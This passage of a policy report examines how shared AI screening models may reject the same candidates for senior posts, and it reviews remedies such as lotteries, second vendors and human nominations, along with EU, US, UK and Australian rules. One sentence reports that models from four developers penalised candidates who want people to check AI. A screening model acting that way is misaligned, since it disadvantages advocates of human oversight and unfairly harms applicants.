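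It is reasonable to object that society would resist a model's influence over who holds power, but people need something specific to oppose. An opposition party can campaign against a minister with close ties to an AI company, but it would struggle to campaign against a five-point lean in a model's screening that takes nine years of appointments to detect.

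## Ways to keep selection diverse and what the law requires

An institution can guard against a screening model's systematic preferences without first proving that they exist. It can fill part of the shortlist at random, use a second model, or ask people to suggest candidates before running any software. Each precaution takes time or money, or slightly reduces accuracy, and some that work well for 2,000 applicants make little sense for a search with 20 candidates. The law mostly leaves the choice to the institution. Current rules on AI in recruitment cover whether a tool treats groups fairly or whether a person checks its output, but none of the main ones covers whether many employers are rejecting the same people.

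### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's idea of fair chances into a procedure. In its purest form, the procedure is a lottery that everyone enters, with each person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim. Someone with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be drawn first as someone with 0.4. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that someone with a very weak claim could then beat someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives the strongest candidates places outright and fills the remaining places by a draw among the people closest to the cutoff.

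Researchers simulated a partial lottery with places for a quarter of the candidates. Half the places went to the top candidates, and a draw among the next group filled the rest, with two people for every place. The share of chosen people expected to succeed fell by about two percentage points. With three or more institutions, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

Drawing lots reduced accuracy only slightly on real data too, partly because the predictions were already poor. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would stay out of work for at least a year. Only 63.3% of the top quarter of predictions were right. The models could hardly distinguish between people near the cutoff, so drawing lots among them lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points.

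The numbers are much smaller for a senior post. In the table, three boards use the same ranking of twenty people, and each shortlists four.

| How each board picks its four (illustration) | Different people on the three shortlists, on average |
|---|---|
| The top four | 4 |
| The top two, and two drawn from the next four | 5.5 |
| The top two, and two drawn from the next ten | 6.9 |
| Three unrelated choices | 9.8 |

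A lottery restores some of the variety that a shared ranking removes, but only if each board holds its own draw. If a vendor drew once and sent every client the result, the same people would still miss out everywhere. A lottery also doesn't help anyone the search never found.

Human inconsistency already adds some chance to selection, but Jain and colleagues don't think it is a good substitute. Inconsistent decisions often follow social biases, so the bad luck repeatedly falls on the same groups.

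Disagreement between models may be a better guide to who should enter the draw than closeness to the cutoff. On the Swiss data, Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on random halves of the records. Anyone all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place. Anyone chosen by only some versions entered a draw, with better odds the more versions had chosen them. For one type of model, the draw decided 32% of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large draw near the cutoff. A search firm could do something similar with several language models. But if all the models share a bias against a candidate, none will choose them, and they will never enter the draw.

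Public bodies that must appoint on merit could probably defend a lottery for the last places on a shortlist if the panel recorded why it could not rank the candidates by merit. A lottery for the appointment itself would be much harder to defend.

### Why a new vendor may not bring a new judgement

A company that wants a second opinion will probably first look for a second vendor, but the new product may run on the same foundation model, search the same database of profiles, or start from a role description that the same chatbot wrote.

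Models from separate developers also make related mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, if two developers' models make errors of similar size and one scores a candidate ten points too low, the other will on average score that candidate up to about 6.5 points too low. A second model may do no better at all if it shares the first model's preference. Mao and colleagues found the penalty for wanting people to check AI in models from all four developers they tested.

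Tools sold under one vendor's name can also be less alike than they look. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes court filings by Workday, which supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Workday says that two companies built three of its screening features and trained them on different data. Bommasani and colleagues conclude more generally that market share is a poor measure of how often the same people lose out, because a single company's models can differ from each other and models from separate companies can be alike.

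In *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), the law firm CMS suggests asking vendors about their training data, what their tools optimise for and how much of the market they serve. A buyer could also test a new screener by running old longlists through it and comparing its picks with another screener's. If two unrelated screeners each pick four people from the same twenty, they will agree on fewer than one on average, and on three or more only about once in 75 searches. Two screeners that regularly agree on three may both be right, but the second adds little, and the money might be better spent on a person who knows the field.

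### Combining models, or training them to fail separately

An ensemble of models recovers some of the information that a single model misses, at least where its members make different mistakes. It helps the lowest-ranked candidates less, because if every institution uses the same ensemble, the same people rank lowest everywhere.

Using several models side by side avoids this. A search firm could have a consultant read the full file of anyone ranked in the top four by at least one of three models, rather than averaging the models' scores. With twenty candidates, that means reading at most 12 files. Applying the same proportion to 2,000 applicants could add hundreds of files, and an inaccurate model would add many weak ones.

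In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer can use a single set of training data to produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. The aim is to spread mistakes over more people rather than to reduce the total.

One method is to train each model on a separate part of the data, which makes the models' mistakes about any one person independent. If each of three models has a 25% chance of misjudging someone, all three will do so only 1.6% of the time. But each model needs as much data as a single model would, so three models need three times as much.

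The other method trains every model on all the data but changes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for *replicable* training methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples of data as long as the random choices stay the same. Because changing the data hardly affects such a model, its mistakes must depend mostly on the random choices, so training with new ones gives each person a fresh chance.

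Retraining on the same data does not help people whose background is missing from it. If one good leader in 100 is a former nurse, a training set of 100 good leaders has a 37% chance of including none, and every model trained on it may then reject nurses. With 500 leaders, the chance falls below 1%, and each further tenfold reduction requires about 230 more leaders. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this no training method can avoid the need for more data.

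Few boards or search firms could use either method. They use language models that someone else trained, and there are too few past appointments to split into parts. The theory also assumes that each training example comes with the right answer, but nobody knows how rejected candidates would have done. A vendor that trains a separate model for each client, as pymetrics did, would be much better placed to try either method.

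### Names that no model proposed

Directors, staff and outside bodies can list candidates before they see what the software suggests. This brings in knowledge that no model has, including knowledge of people whose careers left little trace online. It takes some days of work, which is not much in a search that lasts months.

People nominate those they know, so asking only the directors for names would bring back the old network. Asking several groups that don't know each other should work better. The benefit of nominations also disappears if the software ranks the nominees and the committee reads only the top few, so someone should read every nominee's file in full.

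When there are many applicants, people can check the rejections instead. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* suggests that when AI helps with shortlisting, the selection panel could review a random sample of applications. The sample has to be fairly large. If a tool wrongly rejects one in 20 of the people it turns down, a panel that rereads 20 rejected files has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. With 60 files, the chance is about 5%. In a search with 20 candidates, the panel can read every application.

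### Audits that follow people between institutions

An ordinary audit examines one employer or one tool. An audit across institutions would count how many people rejected by one institution were also rejected by the others. To do that, the auditor has to match each person's records across institutions. Bommasani and colleagues could do so because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity number across all its clients. Employers without a common vendor have no such number, and privacy law may prevent them from creating one.

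Statistical tests are of little use in a single senior search because there are so few candidates. If five of ten men and one of ten women reach the shortlist, the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An auditor could instead run the same invented résumés through several firms' screeners and compare the results, but the firms would have to give access.

| Remedy | With twenty candidates | With 2,000 applicants |
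|---|---|---|
| Lottery near the cutoff | Suits the last places on a shortlist | Suits most cases near the line |
| A different vendor | Worth paying for only if its picks differ in a trial | The same |
| Reading anyone whom one of several models favours | Cheap | May add hundreds of files |
| Models trained to fail separately | Too little data | Possible for a large vendor |
| Names and checks by people | The most useful | Random checks of rejections |
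| Audit across institutions | Invented careers only | Works if vendors share records |

Human nominations come first for a senior search because they are the only remedy here that can add someone whom every model missed.

### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the other rules. It classes AI for recruitment, selection and promotion as high-risk, which permits its use but requires measures to assess and reduce risks and human oversight of the system. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the Act to delay them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards had come out by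 that October.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain which tools count as high-risk and clearly include headhunting. On the Commission's reading, recruitment begins when someone searches a database for potential candidates or approaches them informally, even before a formal process exists. In one example close to executive search, a recruitment agency's tool searches professional sites and the agency's own files for people who meet set criteria, then produces a shortlist. That tool is high-risk even though recruiters make the choice, because human involvement does not change a system's class.

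A tool that writes role descriptions can also be high-risk. It is exempt if it only writes up requirements chosen by a recruiter, but high-risk if it works out the necessary skills itself. Succession Select, in which Claude describes the ideal career, would probably be high-risk if an EU government used it. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts would not avoid the rules, since the Commission would assess the parts together.

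General chatbots are a harder case because classification depends on what the provider says a system is for. A consultant can ask a chatbot to compare candidates even if its developer never offered it for recruitment.

The position of company directors is also uncertain. The draft covers workers and self-employed people in a similar situation. It cites the *Balkaya* case, in which the EU's top court treated a company director who answered to the shareholders as a worker under redundancy law. On that basis, a salaried chief executive may well be covered, though the case for a part-time outside director is weaker. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably doesn't cover an army's promotion tool. Its section on democracy deals with AI meant to influence elections, not AI used to choose ministers.

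The law classifies a tool the same way whether one employer uses it or 500 do. Correcting a shared tool would benefit all its users, so the provider's legal duties may help indirectly. But two tools could each meet every requirement and still reject the same people.

### New York's audits and the Workday case

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, though a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

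City guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, the kind of data an audit of correlated rejections would need. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, as in the pooled test that pymetrics passed. The audit also compares groups and does not check whether several employers rejected the same person. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so they leave out headhunted people who never applied.

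*Mobley v. Workday* deals more directly with a shared screener. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

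On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age. If the court agrees, the members would have to sue one by one. Workday also opposed wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability, which it said would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. Mills reports that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

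Workday also argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. In effect, this is a dispute about monoculture, over whether hundreds of employers with one supplier share a single practice or have many separate ones. A win for the applicants could make a vendor answerable for results across all its clients. But because the case is about discrimination, someone whom every employer rejected for a career gap, or for a sentence about checking AI, would still have a claim only if the rejections also harmed a group that the law protects.

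American law on discrimination claims based on unequal results rather than intent is also unsettled. A 2025 executive order called such claims into question, and Bommasani and colleagues say it is unclear what this will mean for employment law. Connecticut, by contrast, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to Mills.

### Guidance for public services

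The American government wants its agencies to use more AI in hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo of August 27, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) warns that agencies may be losing speed and quality by failing to adopt it (Kupor, 2026). If the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, the memo says the agency must follow a set of risk-management practices or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

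To avoid these practices when AI screens résumés or scores candidates, an official has to do more than sign off on the result. The official has to review the whole application, reach an independent conclusion and justify it from the original documents. If the official merely repeats the AI's reasons for rejecting someone, the AI was the principal basis for the decision. This test is sensible and stricter than a general promise to keep a human in the loop, but it is hard to enforce because someone can read the whole file and still be swayed by a score they saw first. Officials who follow it properly will save less time than the memo suggests.

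OPM is adding AI to the hiring software it supplies to agencies across the government, while the memo asks each agency to assess its own use. If many agencies adopt the same features, each could document careful human review without anyone checking whether the same applicants fail at all of them. The underlying models may still vary somewhat. CBS News reports that OPM's own administrative staff have access to Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

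Britain relies more on disclosure. Central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including each tool's purpose, data and human checks. Succession Select has such a record. Where the records name the underlying model, a reader could count how many departments depend on it, which none of the other rules here makes possible. The records do not measure whether different tools reject the same people, and private search firms and company boards do not publish them. CMS says that existing accountability frameworks focus on individual employers and are poorly suited to a problem that arises between them.

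Australia's 2026 principles are the most practical for a search that uses headhunters. Agencies must follow them and are responsible for the AI that their outside recruiters use. The recruiter must be able to explain how its tools work and how they relate to the qualities the job needs. AI may not make the final decision, and the agency must regularly assess its tools for accuracy and bias. Agencies must also tell candidates, in the job advertisement and the information pack, which AI tools they will use. Someone the software never found would not learn this unless they came across the advertisement themselves. High-risk uses go to a central review committee, which could notice that several agencies rely on the same model, although the principles do not require it to check.

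### Which leaders the rules reach

Most of these rules were written for people who apply for a job and become employees. Many leaders get their posts in other ways.

| | Company directors | Headhunted people who never applied | Military promotion | Political appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear; executives more likely | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Probably exempt | Doubtful |
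| Local Law 144 | Unlikely | No | No | Unlikely |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Not at issue | Not at issue | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| US federal hiring memo | No | Not addressed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK transparency records | No | Yes, if a department's own tool searches for them | Possible, with security exemptions | Only if a department uses such a tool |
| Australian principles | No | Partly, through rules on outside recruiters | No | No |

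Workday's Fetch feature makes the distinction in the second column less clear. It shows recruiters people who applied for earlier jobs, so it can pass over someone for a post they never applied for. The biggest gap is for outside directors of private companies, whom no rule in the table clearly covers. One highly ranked person can also hold several of these directorships.

### What the pymetrics researchers recommend

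Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations, aimed mainly at the United States:

1. Regulators and auditors should test for unequal results in each position, not across all of a vendor's clients together.
2. Agencies should look for people who are shut out of the whole market. They could use their investigative powers to get vendors' data or, where privacy rules prevent them from linking records, watch how long people spend looking for work.
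3. Agencies should find out how many employers depend on the same algorithms.
4. Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give independent researchers access.

There are reasons besides fairness for the third. If a large vendor such as HireVue had a long outage, hiring could stall at thousands of employers at once. It is illegal for employers to agree on wages with their rivals, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that rivals who pool data to train a shared hiring algorithm could weaken competition for workers in a similar way.

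Testing each position separately produces false alarms. Without the correction for running many tests, the share of pymetrics positions that failed for Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%, and regulators may investigate based on the uncorrected figure. A failed test does not prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer can argue that the tool serves a business need and that no fairer tool would meet it.

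The second recommendation has deeper problems. If Hedden and Raghavan are right about fixed numbers of jobs, a high rate of systemic rejection would not by itself show that applicants as a whole had become worse off. Before an agency could set a limit, someone would also have to decide which reasons for agreement are legitimate, as Jo and colleagues point out. Both objections make it harder to write a rule on how much overlap is too much, but neither is a reason not to collect the data.

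Requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data is probably the recommendation that matters most for research. Bommasani and colleagues admit that their findings may discourage other vendors from voluntarily sharing data as pymetrics did. They base the recommendation on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to open their data to researchers. A threshold based on the number of users would probably miss the search firms that fill top posts, which handle few people but matter because of the posts those people get.
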